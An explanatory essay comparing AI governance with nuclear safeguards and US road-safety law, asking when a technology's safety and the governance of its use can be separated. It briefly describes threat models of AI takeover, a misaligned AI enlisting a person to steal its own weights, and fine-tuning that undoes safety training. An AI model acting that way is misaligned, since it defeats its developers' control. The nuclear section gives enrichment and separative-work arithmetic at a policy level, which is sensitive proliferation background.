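# Chokepoints and Generality: When the Use of a Technology Can Be Governed Separately from Its Safety

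## What it means to separate a technology's safety from the governance of its use

Most technologies that can hurt people have two sets of institutions around them. Engineers, testing laboratories and standards bodies try to make the technology work as it should, while legislatures, licensing offices, police and courts decide who may have it and what they may do with it. The two sets often work separately. For example, a brake engineer and a clerk who issues driving licences can each do their job without understanding the other's.

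Researchers disagree about whether the use of artificial intelligence (AI) can also be governed separately from its safety. The disagreement is mostly about general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. One such system may draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry. The disagreement matters in practice because some researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, plan their work as if this separation were possible.

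### The division-of-labour argument

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the case for separation in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, an essay he wrote soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. He argued that if researchers learn to build systems that reliably try to do what their designers want, each developer could decide whether its systems produce sexual content or comment on politics. Customers would choose among the systems, and regulators and legislators would settle the restrictions. Christiano has private views on which uses of AI are good, but he does not think it is his job as an alignment researcher to promote them. His one exception is that nobody should deploy a system with a significant risk of killing everyone. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction at around 10–20%, and he feared that people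 annoyed by overly restrictive chatbots would turn against the research meant to reduce that risk.

The argument depends on a narrow definition of alignment. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano calls an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what that operator wants. He compares it to a human assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned, because the assistant was trying to do what the employer wanted. The definition doesn't specify who the operator is or whether the operator's wishes must be decent, so those questions have to be settled separately.

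Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish "direct" alignment, which means that a system does what its operator wants, from "social" alignment, which also counts the effects on everybody else. In one of their examples, a developer named Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and political polarisation rises. If Mark is dismayed by this, the failure is one of direct alignment. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants and the failure is one of social alignment, although the software is identical in both cases. They argue that direct alignment requires better engineering, while social alignment needs governance because the interests of the operator and the public conflict.

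Some research disputes this division of labour. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a chapter in the tradition of accident research on software-controlled machinery, argues that design choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe. The hazard analysis must also cover the context of use, the people affected and the institutions around the system. If so, an engineer who knows nothing about how a system will be used cannot make it safe. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) goes further and treats alignment as fundamentally a problem of governance, in which the question is whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the research, makes the milder objection that separating technical from normative questions helps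 limit a paper's scope but hides how the two interact.

The other objection is that technical success makes governance harder. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make this argument in *Misalignment or misuse?* about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work. An AGI with goals its makers did not intend might take control away from humanity, which is the usual reason for wanting it aligned. But a would-be dictator also needs an aligned AGI, because a plan with many steps fails if the AGI does not reliably follow it. Other things being equal, better alignment therefore lowers the risk that an AGI takes over and raises the risk that its operator misuses it.

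They do not think this is true by definition. An AI aligned with everyone whose interests count morally would leave no outsiders to harm, and partial alignment might prevent a takeover without giving any operator enough control to cause a catastrophe. They worry about the methods developers actually use, which train models on human ratings to be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful, honest model is also a better source of hazardous information. Harmlessness training counteracts this, but a small amount of further training can overwrite it.

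Much of this is speculation about machines that do not exist, though Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a weaker version of the tradeoff may hold for current systems. The argument also weakens Christiano's position less than it first seems to. A reader of his essay raised a similar concern, asking whether alignment might concentrate power in a few AI developers or governments, which on some views is worse than extinction. Christiano replied that the main danger of concentrated power comes from the falling value of human labour, whatever the number of developers. He granted that alignment may facilitate uses people dislike, but said they should then oppose those uses, or AI development itself, rather than hope that nobody can control AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung end by calling good governance essential.

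Both camps therefore leave the misuse problem to legislators and regulators. Christiano's essay says that these officials ought to decide how people use AI, but leaves open whether they could enforce their decisions. That depends on features of the technology, which other technologies have had in different combinations.

### Four terms

Technical safety is work that makes a technology do what its operator intends without accidents, whoever the operator is. A chainsaw's brake, for example, stops the chain when the saw kicks back, whether the user is a forester or a timber thief. Use governance is the set of rules and institutions that determine who may use a technology and for what purposes. Prescription requirements, for example, leave the tablet unchanged but let a doctor and a pharmacist decide who gets it.

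A chokepoint is an input, place or service that every user must pass through and that someone can watch or close. A bridge is a chokepoint if it is the only way onto an island. If there are also a hundred small boats, the bridge is no longer a chokepoint, and closing it stops only the people without boats. Generality is the range of different purposes that one unmodified artefact can serve. A parking meter has almost no generality, while a kitchen knife has a good deal because it can cut bread, rope or a person.

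Generality and danger are distinct, though easy to confuse. A landmine, for example, is dangerous but has only one purpose. A general artefact is hard to regulate because a rule against its bad uses must leave the good ones alone, and regulators can't tell them apart by examining the artefact.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

The idea of separate institutions for safety and use has its background in a distinction between accidents and misuse, which was a common way to classify AI risks by 2019. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe both categories and argue that they leave something out. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. In misuse, a person uses the system unethically, for instance by faking a video for political disruption. Preventing accidents calls for more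 careful engineers and more robust systems, while preventing misuse calls for changing the motives of malicious people or keeping the technology from them. Technical safety corresponds roughly to the first task and use governance to the second.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that dividing risks into accidents and misuse leaves out structural risk, meaning harm that would come about even if any single person behaved better. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, and on one prominent but still contested reading, this helped to bring on the war and widen it. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. A possible counterpart in AI is software that tracks missile submarines so well that nuclear states stop trusting their ability to retaliate and feel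 pressure to escalate early in a crisis.

The incentives around a technology can also make it less safe. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that braking off. They worried that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

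Later classifications keep the same broad categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last covering effects of wide deployment such as changes in the labour market. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, divides accidents into misalignment, where the AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where it causes harm without knowing. The paper also includes misuse and structural risk, but leaves structural risk out of scope because it often calls for new norms or institutions that a developer cannot easily supply.

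None of these schemes separates its categories cleanly. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights. Negligence is also hard to classify. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), one participant places harm from negligence between accident and misuse, while Rohin Shah replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing. The structural category is a more serious problem for the division of labour, because a safety engineer and a licensing office can each do good work without easing an arms race.

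### When separation is feasible

A technology's safety can be separated from the governance of its use when authorities can enforce rules on use without changing the technology, engineers can do safety work without knowing how it will be used, and society tolerates the misuse that remains. This test is needed because "separation" might otherwise mean two departments of one company or two professions that never meet.

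A rule about who may use a technology can be enforced with or without changing the technology itself. A shop that refuses to sell spray paint to a child leaves the can as it was, but a law requiring child-proof nozzles makes engineers build the rule into the can. AI developers do both. Among the measures against misuse that Shah and colleagues list, restricting a model to vetted users resembles the shop's refusal, while training the model to turn down harmful requests resembles the nozzle. They also point out that techniques for aligning models to arbitrary targets would let governments hold models to loosely worded rules. This would help regulators, but it would also make alignment researchers responsible for building regulation into the model, which is quite different from the division of labour that Christiano described. Korinek and Balwit similarly call for new norms that apply directly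 to AI systems as well as to the people operating them.

Engineers often make a technology safe without considering how it will be used. A lift's cables hold its rated load whoever is riding in it. Medicines are different. A dose that is safe for an adult may kill an infant, so nobody can certify a tablet without considering who will take it. The system-safety objection is, in effect, that AI is more like the tablet. Whether it is probably depends on the fault. A model that invents facts is defective for nearly every user, but how often it can acceptably do so depends heavily on whether it is suggesting recipes or drug doses.

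How much misuse people tolerate depends on the society as much as on the technology, and it can change quickly after a serious incident. Shops sell kitchen knives although some buyers stab people, and the police deal with the stabbings afterwards. This works because each misuse can do only limited harm. The possible harms from general-purpose AI range much more widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that criminals already use it for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, which are the kinds of harm societies have long punished after the event. It also reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not exclude that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A public that tolerates a steady level of fraud may accept no risk of an engineered epidemic, and the same model could be used for both.

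### How developers make and release an AI model

Every possible point of control over AI lies on the path from chips to users. A developer starts with compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply, usually thousands of them in a data centre. During training, these chips run a neural network on an enormous amount of text, images or other data and adjust the network's internal numbers until its predictions improve. The final numbers, called the model's weights, fit in a file. Together with the architecture (the plan of how the numbers connect), they make up a working model. Further training then shapes the model's behaviour, including which requests it refuses. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, whereas developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

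The developer then chooses how people will reach the model. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers and answers requests over a network, so the provider can keep records, block a request or close an account. Some providers also let customers train a hosted model further without giving them the weights. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights and cannot recall them afterwards. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model privately, retrain it or alter its internal workings. Open release has large benefits for research and for people with few resources, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judge it the form of release most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse, because users can reverse the safety training.

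### Chokepoints and generality combined

A technology may or may not have a chokepoint, and it may have few uses or many. There is an older example of each of these four combinations.

| | Narrow range of uses | General range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Chokepoint** | Fissile material | Supercomputers; satellite navigation |
| **No chokepoint** | Motor vehicles | Cryptography |

Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, is hard to produce and has few uses. Cryptography is nearly the opposite, since it is mathematics that anyone can copy and use to protect any message. From these two examples alone, nobody could tell whether scarcity or narrowness of use made the difference, because the two vary together. The remaining cases combine scarcity with broad use. Supercomputers once came from a handful of manufacturers but could run almost any calculation,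 and a navigation system's satellites have a single operator, but their signals guide ships, farmers and missiles.

Motor vehicles fit their box least well. A car can carry anyone for any purpose, but it always does the same thing on the road, where most of the rules apply. The driving licence also isn't a chokepoint in the sense used here, since an unlicensed driver can still start the car. With only one or two technologies in each box, the comparison can show that a combination is possible and suggest why, but it can't establish a general rule.

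General-purpose AI belongs in the right-hand column by definition, but its row is less certain. Advanced chips are physical objects that few firms can make, model weights are a file that can be copied, and a hosted model is a service that its provider can shut off. The same model could change rows when its developer publishes the weights.

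## Fissile material and nuclear safeguards

Fissile material is the best-known chokepoint for a dangerous technology. In a nuclear explosion, each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others, and this chain reaction has to run in about a millionth of a second, before the blast scatters the material. Weapon makers have relied on plutonium and uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235.

Neither uranium-235 nor plutonium comes out of the ground ready for use. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves identically in chemical reactions but is just over 1% heavier, so an enrichment plant has to separate the two by weight. The standard machine is now the gas centrifuge, a cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so operators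 connect hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade, in which each stage passes gas slightly richer in uranium-235 to the next. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Chemists must then extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel, a process called reprocessing.

Making fissile material is the hardest step in building a bomb, and even a government with an excellent weapon design can't build one without it. Inspectors can therefore monitor the material without having to judge the government's intentions. In its safeguards glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the world's nuclear inspectorate, defines diversion under its standard agreement as removing material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown". An inspector who finds eight kilograms of plutonium missing therefore doesn't have to prove what it was meant for.

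### Separate institutions for safety and safeguards

Preventing reactor meltdowns is mainly a national responsibility. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses American power reactors, and other countries with nuclear power have their own regulators. The IAEA publishes safety standards, but for most purposes governments are free to ignore them. Much of the remaining oversight is peer review. Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) send each other reports on their reactors and answer questions about them. Power companies send experts to review one another's plants through an association they founded after the Chernobyl disaster.

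Safeguards, the checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, are binding. They rest on agreements between the IAEA and individual states, and most of these agreements follow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and the IAEA inspects only particular items there. The five weapon states volunteer some of their civilian facilities for safeguards. All these arrangements were in operation in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

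Safeguards are stricter than safety reviews because the inspected party has different motives. A power company doesn't want its reactor to melt down, so good advice is often enough. A government that diverts plutonium will try to hide it, and inspectors have to allow for that. The IAEA bases its inspection criteria on the assumption that a state may already have everything else it needs to turn diverted material into a weapon.

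Safety engineers and safeguards inspectors mostly work independently. Designing emergency cooling doesn't require knowing whether the plutonium in the spent fuel will end up in a warhead, nor does counting fuel rods require knowing whether the cooling works. Their work overlaps in the plant's design, since inspectors want the drawings before construction starts because measuring instruments are easier to fit in a new plant than in an old one. The safeguards rules also leave a gap, because a state may take material out of safeguards to fuel a submarine's reactor, a military use that the treaty permits, if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA.

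### How inspectors account for the material

A state first declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. The operator of each facility keeps a ledger of what arrives and leaves. The operator also periodically measures everything on site, and inspectors check these measurements by weighing containers, analysing samples and recording radiation. They can confirm that fuel in a storage pool is spent fuel by the blue glow it produces in the water.

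Inspectors then compare the ledger with the measurements. The difference is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, extracts another 1,000 kg and ships out 950 kg. The ledger shows 100 kg. If the operator measures only 94 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for.

Whether that is alarming depends on the form of the material the plant handles. If it handles whole fuel assemblies, the figure should be zero, and anything else points to a mistake or diversion. Liquids, powders and gases are harder to measure exactly. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.2% at uranium enrichment plants and 1% at plutonium reprocessing plants. For the plant in the example, 1% of the year's throughput is 10 kg, so the missing 6 kg could easily be measurement error.

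A bomb can be made from 10 kg of plutonium. The agency defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below that level. The example plant could lose a significant quantity of plutonium within its ordinary error, and a larger plant could lose several.

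For this reason inspectors also use seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so. If the seal is intact and the camera has recorded no movement, inspectors can trust their earlier measurement. These devices also make cheating harder. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies and borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection.

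Inspectors can't physically stop anyone from making a bomb, so they also have to raise the alarm early enough for governments to act. The agency estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb components, assuming that it has prepared everything else. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form would take 7–10 days, and pure compounds such as plutonium oxide would take one to three weeks. Material still inside spent fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Separated plutonium therefore needs much more frequent inspections than fresh reactor fuel.

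### One plant for fuel and weapons

Counting matters so much because the equipment shows little about its purpose. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapon makers want about 90%. The gap looks wide, but most of the effort goes into the lower end. Engineers measure that effort in separative work units, using a function that the physicist Paul Dirac derived:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

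Here x is the fraction of uranium-235. A plant that takes in F kilograms of feed and turns out P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste performs this much separative work:

P·V(x of product) + W·V(x of waste) − F·V(x of feed)

One significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, contained in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. If the feed is natural uranium at 0.711% uranium-235 and the waste still holds 0.3%, the plant needs about 6,062 kg of feed and leaves about 6,035 kg of waste, because the amounts of uranium and uranium-235 going in must equal the amounts coming out. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed, so the total is 27.8 × 1.758 + 6,035 × 5.771 − 6,062 × 4.869, or roughly 5,360 units.

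The same formula gives the work done at each point along the way.

| Uranium-235 content | Uranium still in process | Work done so far | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 6,062 kg | 0 | 0% |
| 4.5% (reactor fuel) | 593 kg | 3,700 | 69% |
| 20% | 126 kg | 4,850 | 90% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 5,230 | 98% |
| 90% (weapons grade) | 27.8 kg | 5,360 | 100% |

By the time uranium is enriched enough for a reactor, the plant has done more than two-thirds of the work needed for a bomb, because it has already discarded nine-tenths of the material. This calculation assumes an efficient plant. A plant run for speed would leave more uranium-235 in its waste and use more low-enriched feed, but most of the work would still be done before the uranium reached the bomb-making stage.

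The same centrifuge plant can therefore enrich uranium for reactors or for weapons. Its operators can feed reactor-grade uranium back into the cascades and start making weapons-grade uranium within days. A plant that fuels one large power reactor could enrich enough uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

American officials saw the problem early. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a study of how technology affects arms control, collects their memoranda. In 1955 Gerard Smith, who advised the secretary of state on atomic energy, warned that many countries would soon produce material "equally useful for peaceful or military purposes". In a 1957 estimate, intelligence analysts concluded that a country with fairly large reactors and processing facilities would need relatively little further investment to begin a weapons programme. In another, in 1963, they described the plutonium route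 as well marked, with early stages that looked much like a peaceful programme. State Department planners concluded in 1968, the year of the treaty, that the countries with the most advanced civilian programmes would be the closest to a bomb.

These officials still saw some hope of control, and they wanted inspectors inside the plants. Smith thought monitoring might require complete access, and in 1965 Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, described how it could work for centrifuges. Inspectors would watch the perimeter of the buildings, meter the electricity and measure the uranium going in and coming out. Another official pointed out in 1967 that the United States could often locate a nuclear facility by its own means but could rarely tell what went on inside.

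William Foster, the chief American negotiator of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, admitted that a more comprehensive definition of the forbidden activities was "not possible", so the treaty bans making or acquiring nuclear weapons but leaves enrichment and reprocessing legal under inspection. Governments could accept inspection partly because, as Vaynman and Volpe argue, nuclear technology has so few other uses that an inspector learns little about the rest of a country's army or industry. West German officials feared in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only those of the nuclear industry.

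### Failures and repairs

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors had no right to account for all its nuclear material. The United States and other exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. American diplomats wanted firm limits on sales of enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water technology. Other suppliers refused, and the group agreed only to use "restraint" in selling the most sensitive equipment. It also agreed to make nuclear exports conditional on safeguards, which brought inspectors to some plants in countries outside the treaty.

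Iraq exposed a different weakness. Inspectors had concentrated on whether a state's declaration was correct and had given much less attention to whether it was complete. Iraq had joined the treaty and admitted inspectors to its declared sites, while its scientists worked on enrichment elsewhere. Even a perfect count of the declared material would not have revealed the secret plants. The programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers.

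The IAEA began a reform programme in 1993, and in 1997 it adopted the model for the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. A state with a protocol in force must report on its uranium mines, for example, although ordinary safeguards begin only after the ore has been processed. The added information and access make secret plants harder to supply and easier to find. But the protocol applies only to states that accept it, and some governments with active enrichment programmes have declined.

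In North Korea, inspectors raised the alarm, but diplomacy failed and nobody was willing or able to impose consequences. In 1992 the IAEA's samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production under inspection, but the agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

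Export controls had meanwhile failed in another way. A government can stop centrifuges at the border much more easily than a set of drawings. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs in the 1970s while working in the Netherlands for Urenco, a European enrichment company. He used them to build up Pakistan's enrichment programme, then sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

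Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Khan's network slowed its customers down by supplying incomplete drawings of a difficult centrifuge design, which Urenco had already abandoned, without the practical knowledge of the people who drew them. Pakistan took about six years to complete its version, whereas countries that developed simpler centrifuges on their own averaged two. The shared parts also exposed the network. By 2000 American and British intelligence knew that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they tracked a consignment from the factory to a ship and had it intercepted.

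Montgomery calls the spread of centrifuges a success for non-proliferation overall. That seems too generous, since Pakistan made highly enriched uranium and built a bomb. The description fits Libya much better, since its government gave up its programme soon after the interception. North Korea's first test used plutonium, so Khan's help did not hasten it, although centrifuges later helped to enlarge the stockpile.

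### Centrifuges and the weakening of supply controls

If a determined state can develop simple centrifuges on its own in about two years, it doesn't need to smuggle them in. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could catch. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British studies. Nextgov's *Expert: Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, and that access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s.

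Part of the problem is that centrifuge plants can be small. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and perhaps cost as little as $20 million. The older method, gaseous diffusion, used hundreds or thousands of large compressors to push the gas through barriers, and consumed around 10,000 watts per square metre. A centrifuge plant uses about 160, roughly as much as a restaurant, and leaks so little gas that detectors more than a few kilometres away find nothing.

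Senior American officials had foreseen some of this. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) show them discussing secret centrifuge plants more than fifty years earlier. According to the Archive, Atomic Energy Commission experts thought in 1960 that a country with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, would need about eight years and a more advanced state's help to build a centrifuge plant, and would struggle to keep it completely secret. The commission's staff recommended safeguards and secrecy. Kemp's evidence suggests that secrecy delayed proliferation less than they hoped.

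His argument is stronger for building centrifuges than for building bombs. A state with a working centrifuge still has to build many more, run them together reliably and obtain uranium. By the calculation above, one significant quantity requires about six tonnes of natural uranium, which must first be converted to hexafluoride gas. Inspectors could monitor the plants that make this gas more closely, but six tonnes is only about a lorryload, and a state with its own mine and chemists could avoid those plants too. The chokepoint still exists for a state that wants to move quickly or depends on imports, but it is much weaker than it was in 1968 for a patient state with competent engineers.

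### Iran in late 2026

The IAEA once had a detailed count of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, but EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish the stockpile's size, composition or location. Its last estimate was 440.9 kg, enriched to as much as 60%, as of 13 June 2025, the day Israel began a bombing campaign that the United States later joined. If all of it was at 60%, the stockpile held about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and Iran had already done about 98% of the separative work needed for weapons grade.

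The uncertainty extends to Iran's enrichment plants. Iran declared a new one at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Nuclear facilities were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September, where the reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to only 4.5%, but Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites.

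Iran and Western governments blame each other for the stalled inspections. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". According to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (Associated Press, 2026), Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear facilities. Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme and asked the IAEA to protect its confidentiality.

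The Iranian complaint is self-serving, but inspection does have a real drawback, since knowing exactly where a country keeps its uranium helps attackers as well as inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that inspection data can improve an enemy's plans for striking nuclear sites, though they note that openness has sometimes protected a country. West Germany kept its civilian programme in view during the Cold War so that the Soviet Union could see that it was not building a bomb and had less reason to attack. That kind of reassurance works only if the other side would rather inspect than strike. Air strikes can wreck centrifuges, but they also leave inspectors unable to say where the uranium has gone.

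### Scarcity or politics

Political incentives, rather than the counting of fissile material, may have restrained most countries. Jenkins writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that American specialists have argued since 1945 over whether to restrict the technology or to change governments' reasons for wanting a bomb. In the political explanation, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted few nuclear powers, so they cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and pressed other states to join, some of which demanded concessions in return. Alliances further reduced demand, because a country under American protection had less need for its own weapons and could lose that protection by building them.

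The history since the 1970s favours this account. The spread of centrifuges did not produce the wave of new nuclear powers we would expect if scarce technology had been the main restraint. Kemp counts 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with modest means, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and several of those built their first bombs before centrifuges were widely available. Montgomery adds that Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany explored nuclear weapons and went no further, apparently because they lacked a clear motive. These were rich industrial countries, so a shortage of competent engineers can't explain why they stopped. Kemp concludes that policy may have to return to governments' motives.

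Scarcity of fissile material is a more effective barrier for poorer and less capable states. Iraq and Libya spent years on enrichment without producing a bomb, so the difficulty of making the material evidently mattered there. But Montgomery attributes much of the trouble to bad management, and Libya may have wanted its programme partly as a bargaining chip.

The two explanations also depend on each other. In the 1970s South Korea planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France but dropped the idea after the United States threatened their alliance. The threat was political, but the United States could make it in time because a reprocessing plant was a large, conspicuous purchase from one of very few suppliers. Vaynman and Volpe make a similar point about the treaty. They accept that the superpowers colluded and that weaker states bargained, but argue that these accounts leave out how the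 technology made the deal possible, since inspectors could check it without exposing much else.

Most plausibly, politics explains why most countries that could build a bomb chose not to, and their rivals could believe them because fissile material can be counted. It is hard to say how much politics and counting each contributed, because no government has tried to enforce a ban on nuclear weapons without being able to count the material.

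## Motor vehicles and their drivers

Cars are common, and the technology is not secret. Germany alone has around fifty million registered vehicles, and almost any adult with enough money can buy one. Officials could not govern driving by counting cars the way inspectors count plutonium. Yet one set of institutions makes cars safe and another governs the people who drive them. In the United States, the law divides the work between them.

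### Who governs the car and who governs the driver

Two 1966 statutes established how the United States divides responsibility for road safety between the federal government and the states. The federal government sets safety standards for new vehicles under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, and supports the states' own programmes on drivers and roads under the Highway Safety Act. The main federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists vehicle standards and recalls as federal responsibilities in a fact sheet on automated vehicles. The states license drivers, register vehicles, and write and enforce traffic law.

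The federal standards bind the manufacturer. The brake standard, for example, sets the distance in which a new car must stop on a test track, and engineers can meet it without knowing who will buy the car. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA tests samples of them. If a model fails or has a dangerous defect, its maker must recall it and offer a free remedy.

State rules bind drivers and owners. A state tests new drivers' eyesight, knowledge and skill before it issues a licence, which it can later suspend. It also records who owns each vehicle and issues a number plate. Police can use the plate to trace a car to a name and address, though registration doesn't physically stop anyone from driving badly.

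Leaving vehicle standards to the federal government makes practical sense. Eno Center for Transportation's *NHTSA to States* points out that a single standard lets people drive the same car from coast to coast, whereas fifty different standards would be ruinous for manufacturers. Rules for drivers can vary more because drivers, unlike cars, can adapt at a state border. Someone who drives from Nevada into Utah, for example, becomes subject to a lower alcohol limit (0.05% instead of 0.08%) but doesn't need a different car.

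The federal government still has some influence over drivers, but only through the states. The Congressional Research Service (2020) describes regulating driver behaviour as a power reserved to the states. Congress therefore pays states that take certain steps, such as promoting seat belts or reducing drunk driving, and withholds money from states that refuse to take others. It got every state to adopt a blood alcohol limit of 0.08% or lower by threatening to withhold highway funds.

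### How police deal with an offence

Traffic law works largely because a car does the same kind of thing on the road whatever the journey is for. A burglar and a doctor who drive at 50 miles an hour through a 30 zone commit the same offence, and a police officer can see all of it from the roadside. Rules about speed, sobriety and right of way cover most of the harm that cars do, so nobody has to check why someone is driving.

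In a typical speeding case, an officer measures the car's speed with radar and stops the car. The officer then checks the plate against the state's records to identify the vehicle and asks for the driver's licence to identify the driver. Because the driver is still at the wheel, they can't easily blame someone else. The driver pays a fine or contests it in court. In many states the offence also adds points to the driver's record, and enough points lead to a suspended licence.

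A speed camera photographs a car's plate, which is enough for the state to bill the owner, but the owner may not have been driving. The state needs to know who was driving before it can take away a licence, so many American jurisdictions treat a camera ticket like a parking fine and add no points to anyone's licence.

Drunk driving is harder to see because it depends on the alcohol in the driver's blood. Officers look for signs such as weaving between lanes, or stop cars at checkpoints where state law allows it. If they suspect alcohol, they test the driver's balance and breath. State laws treat driving as consent to a chemical test after a lawful arrest, and a driver who refuses usually loses their licence for a time, even without a conviction. A court may fine or jail a convicted driver, or require a device that prevents the car from starting until the driver passes a breath test.

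A suspended driver might try to get a new licence in another state. To prevent this, NHTSA maintains the National Driver Register, a database of people whose licences states have suspended or revoked. State licensing offices check it before they issue a licence, and the U.S. Department of Transportation says it also helps police take these drivers off the road.

### The misuse that remains

An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, down from 39,254 the year before, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). The decline continued in the first half of 2026, when 16,750 people died, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. That is 1.02 deaths for every 100 million miles driven, the second-lowest half-year rate on record.

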